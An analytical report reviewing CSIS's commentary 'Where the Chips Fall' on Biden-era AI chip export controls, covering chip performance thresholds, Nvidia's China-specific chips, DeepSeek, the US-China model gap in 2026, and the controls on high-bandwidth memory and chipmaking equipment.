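# CSIS's "Where the Chips Fall" and the record of Biden-era AI chip export controls, 2022 to 2024

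## What the commentary is and how the export controls work

*Where the Chips Fall* is a commentary on the Biden administration's export controls, which were meant to keep advanced computer chips, and the means of making them, out of China. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research institute in Washington, published it on 12 December 2024. Companies use these chips by the thousand to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. American firms design the best of them, and a small number of firms in the United States and allied countries make the machinery that chip factories need. China depended on both, which gave the US government leverage.

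"Where the Chips Fall" is a piece of fewer than 3,000 words by Barath Harithas, then a senior fellow in CSIS's economics programme, and Andreas Schumacher, a former visiting fellow there. CSIS lists it as a commentary, not a report. They call it "a practical guide" to the export controls of 2022 to 2024, and promise to explain American motives, the gaps in enforcement, and how Washington and Beijing reacted to each other's moves.

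"Where the Chips Fall" is by Harithas and Schumacher. It is easy to misattribute to Gregory C. Allen, who directs an AI centre at the same institute and has written longer papers on the same rules, and the commentary's heading "Strangling with Intent" is close to a phrase of his. Three of Allen's papers are useful for checking the commentary: *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (October 2022), *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* (December 2024) and *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025). Allen relies partly on interviews with officials and people in the chip industry, while Harithas and Schumacher cite none.

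### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls and decides on licence applications. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS keeps a list of goods, software and technology that shows which destinations require a licence for each entry. In October 2022 it added entries for high-performance chips and for computers that contain them, and required a licence to send either to China.

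Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications. The first package of controls, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), set a "presumption of denial" for most applications, meaning that BIS would refuse them unless the applicant showed good reason to approve them. As an exception, BIS would review applications case by case for chipmaking items going to plants in China whose owners have their headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries. Allen described the policy on AI chips as "de jure a new license requirement but de facto a ban".

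BIS can also require a licence because of how the buyer will use an item or who the buyer is. The rules on use cover, for example, anything an exporter knows will go into a Chinese supercomputer. The regulations count having reason to know as knowledge, and BIS publishes "red flags", warning signs that an exporter must resolve before making a sale. BIS restricts specific buyers through the Entity List, a register of named organisations to which exports need a licence that the agency usually refuses. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments approves every change to the list. The telecommunications company Huawei was added in May 2019 and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, in December 2020, according to the timeline in CSIS's *Collateral Damage*.

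Export controls that name specific buyers can be evaded through intermediaries. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales ended, but Allen reports that shell companies kept buying the chips and the university built new supercomputers with them. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to make civilian technology available to the armed forces, made it even harder to separate permitted customers from forbidden ones. BIS's 2022 rules therefore covered sales of AI chips to anyone in China, including American companies with data centres there.

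US export law also covers some goods made outside the United States, which matters because most advanced chips are made in Asia. It reaches these goods in two ways. The first is the de minimis rule, which applies to a foreign-made product once American content exceeds a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. Allen gives the example of a country that builds a missile around an imported American rocket engine. The engine may be a large enough part of the missile for US law to apply to the whole thing. BIS can lower the share, and in December 2024 it did so to zero for certain chipmaking machines that contain a US-origin chip.

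The foreign direct product rule instead depends on how a product was made, so it can cover a product that contains nothing American. In 2020 the first Trump administration used this principle to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for much of the world, from making chips designed by Huawei, on the ground that TSMC's factories relied on American equipment. The October 2022 package added two rules of this type, for advanced computing items and for supercomputers, and widened an existing one for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in the preamble to its December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), that each such rule applies to a particular combination of item, destination, user or use, so they do not cover everything made with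 American tools.

The effect of this legal reach depends on what companies stand to lose. Allen writes that Washington does not expect Chinese companies inside China to obey. The rules constrain American and allied companies, which face legal and financial trouble if BIS catches them breaking the law.

### The three packages and their aims

On 1 September 2022, news emerged that the Commerce Department had written to Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of AI chips, restricting sales of their best products to China. On 16 September, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the reasoning in a speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational ones, "such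 as advanced logic and memory chips".

The first full package followed on 7 October 2022. It restricted AI chips, supercomputer projects, chipmaking equipment and the parts used to build it, and it barred Americans from helping certain Chinese chip factories without a licence. According to the accompanying press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the equipment controls took effect immediately, the limits on Americans' work on 12 October and the chip controls on 21 October.

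BIS revised the package on 17 October 2023. One new rule changed the limits that define a controlled chip and extended the licence requirement to more countries, while another added chipmaking equipment. The same day, BIS added thirteen more Chinese entities to the Entity List: two chip developers and their subsidiaries. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023) described the purpose of the revisions as curbing workarounds to the original rules. BIS issued corrections and clarifications in April 2024.

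The last package of controls within the commentary's scope dates from 2 December 2024, ten days before the commentary. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the package covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and, for the first time country-wide, high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Exporters had until 31 December to comply with many of the new controls.

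Harithas and Schumacher misdate the first controls. Their heading reads "September 2022 Export Controls", perhaps because they begin with Sullivan's speech, and the abridged Chinese translation that Peking University issued the following March, Harithas and Schumacher (2025), repeats the error. This doesn't damage their argument, but a bigger problem is that they merge two passages of the speech, so that Sullivan appears to call for the largest possible lead in "force multiplier technologies like AI". Sullivan applied "force multipliers" to computing, biotechnology and clean energy alike, and spoke of the largest possible lead in connection with technologies such as chips. The difference affects how one judges the policy, because a country can keep its lead in chips while its lead in AI shrinks.

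BIS put the military case first. In October 2022 it said it wanted to limit China's access to chips and its development of AI for purposes such as nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, battlefield decision-making and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. By December 2024 its stated objectives were to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare and to impair China's effort to build its own chip industry. Allen finds that all three packages also aimed to spare American companies some of the cost by letting them keep selling less advanced products to China. Officials called this combination a "small yard, high fence," meaning tight controls on a few technologies.

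### What Harithas and Schumacher argue

"Where the Chips Fall" describes the first package as a series of restrictions, each closing a way around the one before. The package blocked China from buying advanced chips, then from getting the design software and machines to make its own, and finally from getting the components to build those machines. Allen had described the same structure in October 2022 as four "chokeholds", and he explains more clearly how the software restriction was supposed to work. A Chinese designer might pirate American design software or keep using copies it had bought earlier. But the foreign direct product rule would stop factories abroad from manufacturing its high-end AI chips, and factories in China were well behind.

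The words "first", "then" and "finally" in the commentary describe the logic of the package, not its timing. BIS announced the whole package on one day, and the equipment controls took effect two weeks before the chip controls.

In the rest of the piece, Harithas and Schumacher distinguish three kinds of failure: technical gaps, where BIS measured the wrong thing or relied on a fixed limit; legal circumvention, where companies stayed just inside the rules; and illegal evasion, such as smuggling. They argue that each update dealt with the known cases, but the same kinds of problems then recurred in new forms.

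| Kind of gap | After the October 2022 package | After the October 2023 package |
|---|---|---|
| Technical gap | BIS relied on the speed at which chips exchange data, and underrated large numbers of weaker chips | BIS had paid too little attention to high-bandwidth memory |
| Legal circumvention | Nvidia sold China modified chips, the A800 and H800, that fell under the limit | Equipment makers could supply Chinese factories from plants outside the United States |
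| Illegal evasion | Chinese firms could buy through subsidiaries abroad, and built up stockpiles | Smugglers moved chips and whole servers, in some orders worth over $100 million |

"Where the Chips Fall" sorts the problems with the controls into categories such as technical gaps, legal circumvention and illegal evasion. This is useful because a badly chosen limit calls for a different remedy from a smuggling ring, but the categories are rough. The limit on data-exchange speed counts as a technical gap in the discussion of BIS and as legal circumvention in the discussion of Nvidia, though both describe the same episode. A more serious problem is that the commentary classifies some lawful conduct as illegal evasion. Allen had pointed out in October 2022 that the new rules did not apply to a Chinese-owned company operating in, say, India. Such a company could buy the chips lawfully and would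 break the law only by sending them on to China. Stockpiling ahead of a ban is also lawful. For 2024, the commentary needs two extra headings, one for Huawei affiliates that the Entity List had missed and one for an advanced SMIC factory connected by a bridge to a factory for older chips.

The scheme also does not account for delay, which Allen considers one of the greatest weaknesses of American policy. Washington and its allies had updated the controls about once a year. Chinese buyers could respond much faster and stockpile whatever they expected BIS to restrict next. Even a rule with no technical gaps would be much less effective if it arrived a year late.

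Harithas and Schumacher conclude that success "will hinge on" other countries adopting the controls. Barring an American company from selling China a machine does little if a Japanese or South Korean company will sell it an equivalent. They name two obstacles, political instability in allied countries and American trade policy. On the first, they point to South Korea's declaration of martial law that month and to fragile coalitions in Japan and Germany. On the second, aggressive tariffs or heavy-handed negotiation could put off the governments whose help Washington needs. They also warn that China has begun to retaliate by restricting critical minerals and investigating an Nvidia acquisition from four years before.

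The general point about allies in *Where the Chips Fall* is sound, and Allen had made it in 2022, when he called the first package "fundamentally unilateral". But the paper overstates how far the allies had already come. It says that Japan and the Netherlands have "equivalent restrictions", but Allen notes that allied governments had yet to impose comparable controls on components for Chinese equipment makers. It also lists South Korea and Singapore among the countries to which Washington has offered carve-outs, though neither is among the 33 countries that the December 2024 package exempts from certain of its equipment rules. For South Korea, the wording is defensible if "offered" means that the country will be exempted once it adopts equivalent controls, which is how officials explained the matter to Allen. Another CSIS paper, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement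 AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, examines whether allied governments have the legal power to impose such controls in the first place.

The commentary contains little about Chinese AI, although the controls it discusses were meant to "degrade" Chinese AI over time. It names no Chinese model, gives no figure for the computing power available to Chinese developers, and does not compare what happened with what would have happened without the controls. Allen raised that question in March 2025, asking how much further along China might be if Washington had done nothing. He thought it "entirely possible" that China would already be ahead, since before the controls its leading firms were producing more AI patents than their American rivals and spending nearly as much on data centres. His argument rests on plausibility, and he does not estimate the size of the difference. But this is the right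 comparison to attempt, and a list of loopholes, however accurate, cannot replace it, because controls with loopholes may still leave Chinese developers with far fewer good chips than they would otherwise have bought.

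## The performance limits on AI chips and their effect on Chinese AI models

Training a large AI model means splitting the calculation among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. So when BIS first defined a controlled AI chip in October 2022, it set one limit on how fast the chip calculates and another on how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

### The 2022 limits and how Nvidia got under them

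The 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the processing limit at 4,800. To compare a chip with the limit, an exporter multiplied the operations the chip could perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. In the rule's example, a chip performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, and the product is 4,800 either way. For a chip that worked at several bit lengths, the highest product counted. The higher speeds that chipmakers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, did not count. BIS later named the measure total processing performance (TPP).

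The other limit was an interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting traffic in both directions but not traffic to the chip's working memory. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits.

Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip until late 2022, barely reached both limits. Nvidia advertises it at 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 4,992, and an interconnect bandwidth of exactly 600 GB/s. To keep selling the chip in China, Nvidia had to lower only one of these figures, and it chose bandwidth. The resulting A800 calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 GB/s. Nvidia also reduced the interconnect bandwidth of its newer H100 to make a Chinese version, the H800.

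The speed of this response surprised US officials. Government sources told Allen, in his March 2025 paper for CSIS, that they had expected Chinese customers to be left with the V100, a much slower chip from 2017. They assumed that designing a chip that exceeded one limit but not the other would take Nvidia the usual several years. They didn't realise that Nvidia could alter chips it had already made. Manufacturing defects are common in advanced chips, so Nvidia builds in spare parts and tiny electrical fuses that it can blow to switch off faulty parts. Industry sources told Allen that the company blew fuses on A100s to slow their interconnect and sold the result as the A800. The H800 needed some minor redesign.

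Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022. It changed the limits in October 2023, and the new ones took effect that November. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China over roughly the same year, although this includes products that have little to do with AI. The technology news site The Information reported that the A800 and H800 performed so close to the originals that Chinese buyers had effectively no reason to smuggle. Allen doesn't name his sources for what officials knew and when, but the year between the first rule and its correction is a matter of public record. It is a clear example of the delay he criticises in American policy generally.

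Harithas and Schumacher describe the loophole differently, writing that manufacturers could understate a chip's interconnect speed, or sell chips with "configurable" speeds and adjust them after the sale. The second method would not have worked, because the 2022 rule already covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted speed. The first is a little more plausible, since BIS assumed a chip's speed to be the highest value its manufacturer claimed. But Nvidia did neither. The A800's interconnect really was slower, and buyers could not restore the speed because Nvidia had limited it by blowing a fuse.

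"Where the Chips Fall" gives the H800's interconnect speed as 300 GB/s. The usual published figure is 400 GB/s, the same as for the A800, so the 300 GB/s figure looks like an error. The difference has no legal consequence, since both figures are well under the 600 GB/s limit.

### The 2023 limits

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect limit and added a limit on performance density, meaning computing power for a given area of silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defined the two measures as follows:

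TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication. The applicable die area is the area of the chip's logic silicon made with "non-planar" transistors, the three-dimensional type used in advanced manufacturing.

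The entry for controlled chips in the export regulations, 3A090, then had two paragraphs. A chip fell under a paragraph if it met either of that paragraph's conditions.

| Condition | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

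Paragraph a covers the most powerful chips, and BIS normally refuses to license the data-centre models for China. Paragraph b covers weaker data-centre chips that a developer with enough money could still use to train large AI systems. A company could sell these to China under a new exception if it notified BIS first and the government did not object within 25 days. The exception did not cover military users.

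BIS added density to stop buyers from assembling the power of a restricted chip out of many smaller ones. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die of about 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or 6.04. If Nvidia cut the design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, below the 4,800 threshold, but the area would also halve, so the density would still be 6.04 and the chip would meet condition a.2. Quarter-size chips, with a TPP of 1,248, would meet none of the four conditions, but a buyer would need four times as many chips and far more connections between them.

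The table below applies both tests to the A100, the A800 and the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 revision. It uses Nvidia's advertised speeds and the commonly published die areas.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Interconnect | Controlled under the 2022 test? | Controlled under the 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 600 GB/s | Yes, it reaches both limits | Yes, under a.1 and a.2 |
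| A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 400 GB/s | No, the interconnect is too slow | Yes, under a.1 and a.2 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.91 | 900 GB/s | No, the TPP is too low | No |

The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 below the b.1 threshold. Its density of 2.91 is also below the 3.2 threshold in b.2, because the H20 uses the same large die as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with much of the processing capacity unavailable. The formula counts the whole area, so the unused silicon lowers the density. A chip with the same TPP on a die of 740 square millimetres or less would have fallen under b.2.

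So Nvidia again designed a chip, the H20, to fit just under the limits. The A800 had kept all of the A100's processing speed, but the H20 has less than half of it. The H20 kept a fast interconnect and fast memory, which make it much better at running finished models than at training new ones. It remained legal to sell to China throughout 2024.

"Where the Chips Fall" misdescribes the 2023 revision when it says that BIS lowered the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600. BIS kept 4,800 as the limit for chips of any performance density, and the 1,600 threshold applies only to chips with a performance density of at least 3.2. If BIS had made 1,600 the general limit, it would have banned the H20. The paper also gives the unit as "Giga operations per second", but TPP is measured in trillions of operations per second, not billions, and multiplied by bit length.

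Note 2 of entry 3A090 exempts a chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres, so long as its TPP is below 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to avoid restricting more and more consumer chips as these improved. "Where the Chips Fall" presents this "datacenter criterion" as an additional test, meant to bring in chips designed for networking in large systems, which is closer to the reverse of what BIS wrote. A data-centre chip can be controlled when a gaming chip with the same performance figures is not. But no chip becomes controlled merely because it is good for networking, and BIS had just removed the only limit that measured networking.

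Harithas and Schumacher are right, though, that the revision was aimed at large numbers of weaker chips.

### DeepSeek and the argument about efficiency

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, became the main evidence in the debate over whether the controls worked. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, the following month. Allen judged its models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024. According to DeepSeek, training V3 took 2.788 million hours of processing on H800 chips. At an estimated $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The cost was so low that many commentators concluded that the controls had failed or that advanced chips mattered less than previously thought.

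The $5.576 million is much less than the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek stated in its paper that the figure excludes the hundreds of experiments before the final run. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, estimated that the company had 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s, 10,000 A100s and 10,000 H100s, and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. Ten thousand H800s could have supplied the final run's 2.788 million GPU hours in under twelve days. If SemiAnalysis is even roughly right, the final run used a small part of DeepSeek's computing power.

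DeepSeek's claim that it trained V3 on H800s may not be true, since it would have had good reason to hide any H100s, which were never legal to sell to China. But many of its engineering improvements are ways of coping with a slow interconnect, and the analyst Ben Thompson took this as strong evidence that it used H800s. Allen agrees, but notes that this doesn't rule out other chips elsewhere in the company. If V3 was trained on H800s, it shows what a Chinese company could do with chips that the 2022 rule failed to stop. It is weak evidence about the 2023 rule's effect, because DeepSeek could have bought the H800s before that rule was introduced.

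DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Allen also cites him as saying that Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power to get the same results, and attributes this to their using H800s instead of H100s. That reading is doubtful, because the H800 is about as fast as the H100 at the arithmetic used for AI, and a slower interconnect alone is unlikely to quadruple the computing power needed. Liang may also have been counting the effects of weaker training methods and data. Another sign of a shortage came in early 2025, when DeepSeek had outages and stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it more likely that DeepSeek had too few chips to meet demand.

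Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued instead that by limiting China's access to advanced chips, the United States had "inadvertently spurred its innovation", and that DeepSeek's efficiency was a direct response. Allen grants that the controls influenced which problems Chinese engineers worked on, since improvements suited to the H800 were the most attractive ones open to them, but he makes three replies.

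One of Allen's replies is that AI companies everywhere were already trying to do more with each chip because it saves them a lot of money. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms and model designs make AI training about three times as efficient every year, and Allen considers DeepSeek's gains a continuation of that trend. High-Flyer was also obsessed with computing efficiency before any controls existed, because high-frequency traders make money by being nanoseconds faster than their rivals. This seems the strongest of his replies, or at least the best supported.

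Another reply is his point that without the controls China might be ahead by now. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser at Allen's centre, said of DeepSeek that with more computing power "God knows how capable they would be". xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had 200,000 H100s in early 2025. SemiAnalysis attributed a quarter as many comparable chips to DeepSeek, and most of those were H20s. This reply doesn't contradict Zhang, because scarcity could have made Chinese engineers more inventive and still left China worse off overall.

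Allen's remaining reply is that Nvidia could sell every chip TSMC made for it, so any chip that didn't go to China went to someone else, usually an American company. Larry Ellison of Oracle described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive to take more of their money. The argument holds for chips that China was prevented from buying, but not for the A800s and H800s of 2022 and 2023, which Nvidia made in large numbers and shipped to China while American customers waited.

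Efficiency also helps whoever has the most chips. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, so American companies could apply them to much larger clusters. Allen therefore expected the controls to have their greatest effect later, as the computing power used for leading models grew tenfold and then a hundredfold.

### The gap in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, the best Chinese model available for download was, by one measure, about three months behind the best American model on public sale. For each open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, identified the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now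 led with 368.

The lag was 130 days when DeepSeek-R1 was released and 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters in November. It grows daily until another Chinese model comes out. These figures suggest that the gap has narrowed since early 2025, or at least hasn't widened, contrary to what Allen expected. But two or three releases are weak evidence of a trend, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging models from different years by a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

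The comparison also omits some models on both sides. American laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, as Raschka points out, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a somewhat larger gap, about 4.4 months, from the length of the tasks that models can complete. It compares open models with closed ones regardless of country, so it is only a rough guide to China. If the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, a 4.4-month gap means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can.

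H800s bought in 2023 can't explain why Chinese models were still this close three years later. One explanation is that Chinese developers never lost access to better chips. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) that they still train on cutting-edge Nvidia hardware, either smuggled or rented abroad. In 2026 Washington also loosened its restrictions on Nvidia's H200, a chip far above the 2023 thresholds, in return for a quarter of the sales revenue, but American conditions and Beijing's reluctance have held up purchases.

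The other leading explanation is distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it with a competitor's model saves much of the cost of discovering how to build one, and OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek may have done so. Allen finds the evidence "quite strong" because early DeepSeek models often said they were ChatGPT when asked. This suggests distillation, but the models could also have picked up the habit from the large amount of ChatGPT-written text on the internet.

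Distillation matters for judging the chip limits because the limits do nothing to prevent it. The costly original research happens in American data centres, and a Chinese company needs only the American models' answers and enough chips to train on them. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that the growing use of distillation could undercut the chip controls. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, December 2026) separates what China produces with its own computing power, talent and data from what it derives from the United States. The essay puts distillation in the second group, along with smuggled chips and espionage. It singles out distillation because its influence is "plausibly significant" and it may be comparatively easy to stop. The essay argues that a three-month gap doesn't measure how fast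 China could advance alone, since part of its progress depends on American models continuing to improve.

Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, also describes borrowing in the other direction, with prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. This doesn't explain the gap, but it makes it harder to treat the two countries' models as separate lines of development.

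New US restrictions may provide a better test of how much the chips matter. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres in third countries. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. Washington is also trying to curb distillation, so if the gap widens, it will be hard to tell which of the two measures widened it.

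## The controls on memory and chipmaking equipment and their effect on Chinese chip production

The limits on AI chip sales would matter much less if Chinese companies could make equivalent chips at home, and Huawei was already trying. By 2024 it had its own line of AI chips, Ascend, and a domestic manufacturer, SMIC, but it still bought the memory for them abroad, mostly from Samsung of South Korea. The December 2024 package restricted that memory and tightened the existing controls on the chipmaking machines SMIC needs.

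### High-bandwidth memory

An AI processor has to read data from memory before it can calculate with it, and much of that data is the model itself. If a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, an Nvidia H100 must read all 70 gigabytes to generate one fragment of a word for one user. The H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, so the read takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic, roughly two operations per parameter, takes about 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's advertised 8-bit speed, so the processor is idle more than 99 percent of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users from each read, and training reuses data more heavily. With one module of ordinary memory, at 25 gigabytes a second, the same read would take 2.8 seconds.

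High-bandwidth memory (HBM) gets its speed from stacks of memory chips joined by thousands of vertical connections and placed next to the processor. Harithas and Schumacher say it is more than 130 times as fast as ordinary memory, but they compare a single ordinary module with all five stacks on an H100. One stack is about 27 times as fast as the module. Their claim that HBM is a natural target for controls is better supported, since three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix had 53 percent of the market in 2023, Samsung 38 percent and Micron 9 percent. The two Korean firms use American equipment, so the foreign direct product rule brings their memory under US law.

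In the December 2024 rule, BIS measures HBM as follows:

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimetres

BIS chose density over plain bandwidth because a chip designer could otherwise use a larger number of small stacks at little extra cost.

The rule contains two thresholds, 2 and 3.3. A company needs a licence to send separate HBM stacks to China if they exceed 2, and BIS noted that every stack then in production did. An exporter may be able to ship stacks below 3.3 without a licence under an exception. The table applies both thresholds to typical stacks, using commonly published bandwidths and approximate footprints.

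| Memory | Bandwidth | Area | Density | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2, standard | 256 GB/s | 92 mm² | 2.8 | Licence required, but the exception is possible |
| HBM2, fastest | 307 GB/s | 92 mm² | 3.34 | Licence required, just outside the exception |
| HBM2E | 461 GB/s | 110 mm² | 4.2 | Licence required |
| HBM3 | 819 GB/s | 121 mm² | 6.8 | Licence required |

Harithas and Schumacher write that the controls ban HBM "from HBM2E". That is roughly the practical effect, but HBM2 is controlled too. Allen's December 2024 paper gives 3.3 as the point where country-wide controls begin, which isn't what BIS wrote. But officials did tell him that they meant to allow HBM2 exports with strict checks, and they used the exception to do so.

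The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed friendly country. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the memory must go straight to the plant that will package it. With a narrow exception, the finished chip must stay below the AI chip thresholds. In some cases the exporter must also count the memory stacks that come back inside finished chips, and it can't ship more until it resolves any discrepancy of more than 1 percent.

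These conditions rule out Huawei's Ascend chips. Allen recognises this when he describes the rule, but later in the paper he expects Huawei to rely on "legally acquired HBM2" or smuggled memory. Huawei could lawfully have only the HBM2 it had bought before the rule for its Ascend chips.

The memory control does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor, so only the chip thresholds apply. Nvidia could therefore keep selling China the H20, which carries HBM3, while Huawei could no longer buy HBM3 for its own chips. Allen expected this to give Nvidia a lasting performance advantage over its Chinese competitors.

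But Huawei had plenty of time to prepare. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that Washington was likely to restrict HBM, and Chinese companies were stockpiling it by early August. Exporters did not have to comply with the memory controls until the end of December. Industry sources told Allen for his March 2025 paper that Huawei had stored enough HBM, mostly from Samsung, for at least a year of its planned production. The controls could therefore do little to reduce Huawei's output in 2025, even if every exporter complied. Allen criticizes the government for losing the advantage of surprise.

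### How SMIC makes 7 nm chips

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting light through a patterned mask, and the wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be:

Smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The value of k depends on the process but can't fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (nm) and an aperture of 1.35, which limits the half-pitch to about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, use 13.5 nm light and an aperture of 0.33, for a limit of about 10 nm. "7 nm" is a trade name for a generation of chips whose finest wiring has a half-pitch of around 20 nm, which is too fine for a single DUV exposure to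 print.

Multipatterning gets around the limit by splitting a dense pattern across several exposures, each with lines further apart. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way. The method is slow and expensive because each extra exposure requires more etching, deposition and cleaning, and the patterns must line up to within a few nanometres.

SMIC reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018, but export controls blocked the sale, according to Allen's (2025) testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. SMIC turned to multipatterning with DUV machines instead.

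SMIC was making 7 nm chips before the October 2022 controls, so it did not develop the process in response to them. Allen says SMIC was selling the chips by July 2022 at the latest, and his March 2025 paper puts the start of production in July 2021. These dates don't support Harithas and Schumacher's description of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 smartphone with a 7 nm SMIC processor, as "the most dramatic demonstration" that Washington had underestimated China's ability to work around technical thresholds.

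The 2022 rule covered SMIC's 7 nm plant, because it restricted equipment for any Chinese plant making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below. The phone shows that the rule failed to stop production already under way. Alan Estevez, who led BIS, had claimed that the controls would shut it down, but SMIC kept going with machines it already owned and others that Chinese buyers continued to obtain. Allen nonetheless credits the controls with a large effect on volume, since SMIC had once expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7 nm wafers a month and in late 2024 was making a few tens of thousands.

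### The equipment rules of December 2024

The United States requires a licence to export chipmaking machines to anywhere in China if they are useful only for advanced chips. Machines that plants also use for older chips need a licence only for particular buyers or uses, so the seller has to know what the buyer will make.

In December 2024 BIS added machines to both groups. The country-wide list gained equipment for etching the deep holes that carry connections through an HBM stack. Several additions to the other group were aimed at multipatterning, such as tools that measure how well successive exposures line up and software that divides a pattern among them. BIS also covered technology for raising the output of controlled DUV machines, since a faster machine makes up for some of the time the extra exposures take.

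"Where the Chips Fall" presents the main new category, 3B993, as a potent extension of American control, and it was one for SMIC and other named companies. But BIS also moved seven kinds of equipment into 3B993 from the country-wide list, reasoning that plants making older chips had legitimate uses for them. That move loosened the controls on Chinese plants that made only older chips.

The controls left the offshore gap that the commentary describes. An American company could not send a restricted machine to an advanced Chinese plant from a US factory, but it could sell the same machine from a factory abroad if the machine fell outside US jurisdiction and no Americans took part. Allen reports that American equipment makers had greatly expanded their foreign manufacturing over the previous five years to keep shipping to China lawfully. BIS also found that Chinese companies of concern were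 still buying foreign-made machines.

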